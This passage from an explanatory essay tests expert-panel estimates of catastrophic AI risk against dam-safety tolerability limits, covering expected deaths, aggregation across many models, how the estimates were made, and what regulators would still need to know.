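The bureau also considers expected deaths, and the case for reducing a risk grows when these exceed about one per thousand years. Even if the panel overestimated the risk from dangerous AI capabilities a hundredfold, and only one catastrophe in a hundred killed a million people, the expected deaths would be 4.7 a year, or 4,700 times the bureau's threshold.

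The superforecasters' estimate also exceeds the limit used in dam safety. A 0.01% chance of 800 million deaths is 80,000 expected deaths, or about 10,000 a year between 2022 and 2030. So the claim that AI risk is intolerable by dam safety standards does not depend on trusting the Delphi panel. But because 21.5% and 0.01% both exceed the limit, it can't help us decide which estimate to believe. Pandemics and nuclear war would exceed it too, and nobody can close them down as they could a dam.

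The two probabilities are also not comparable because the limit applies to one dam, while the yearly figure for dangerous capabilities covers every model, user and accident in the world. An owner of 500 dams, each with exactly a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, would face about a 4.9% chance every year that at least one failed, which is slightly more than that figure. The consequences are very different, since few dams could kill a million people, but a fairer equivalent of the dam limit would be a limit for each model or developer.

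The estimates also differ in quality. Dam engineers use expert judgement too, so subjectivity alone does not make the Delphi figures unsuitable. The engineers break a failure into steps, such as a flood of a certain height, a gate that jams and water that erodes the foundation, and they can check some of these steps against measurements and the record of past failures. The Delphi panellists instead gave one number for the whole path from an AI capability to a global disaster.

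Peter Slattery, another of the study's lead researchers, describes the results more cautiously than the word "intolerable" suggests. "We're not saying these things are definitely going to happen," he says in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, where he presents the results as a guide to what deserves attention now. The figures are good enough for that purpose, but showing that a developer has crossed a legal limit would require evidence about that developer's own models and safeguards.

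When a risk fails a test of tolerability, someone still has to decide what to do about it. A dam's owner can compare the cost of a stronger spillway with the deaths it would prevent, and can lower the water level in the meantime. Saeri and colleagues did not ask their panel what any measure against AI risks would cost or how well it would work, so a regulator who accepted all their probabilities would still have to find that out.
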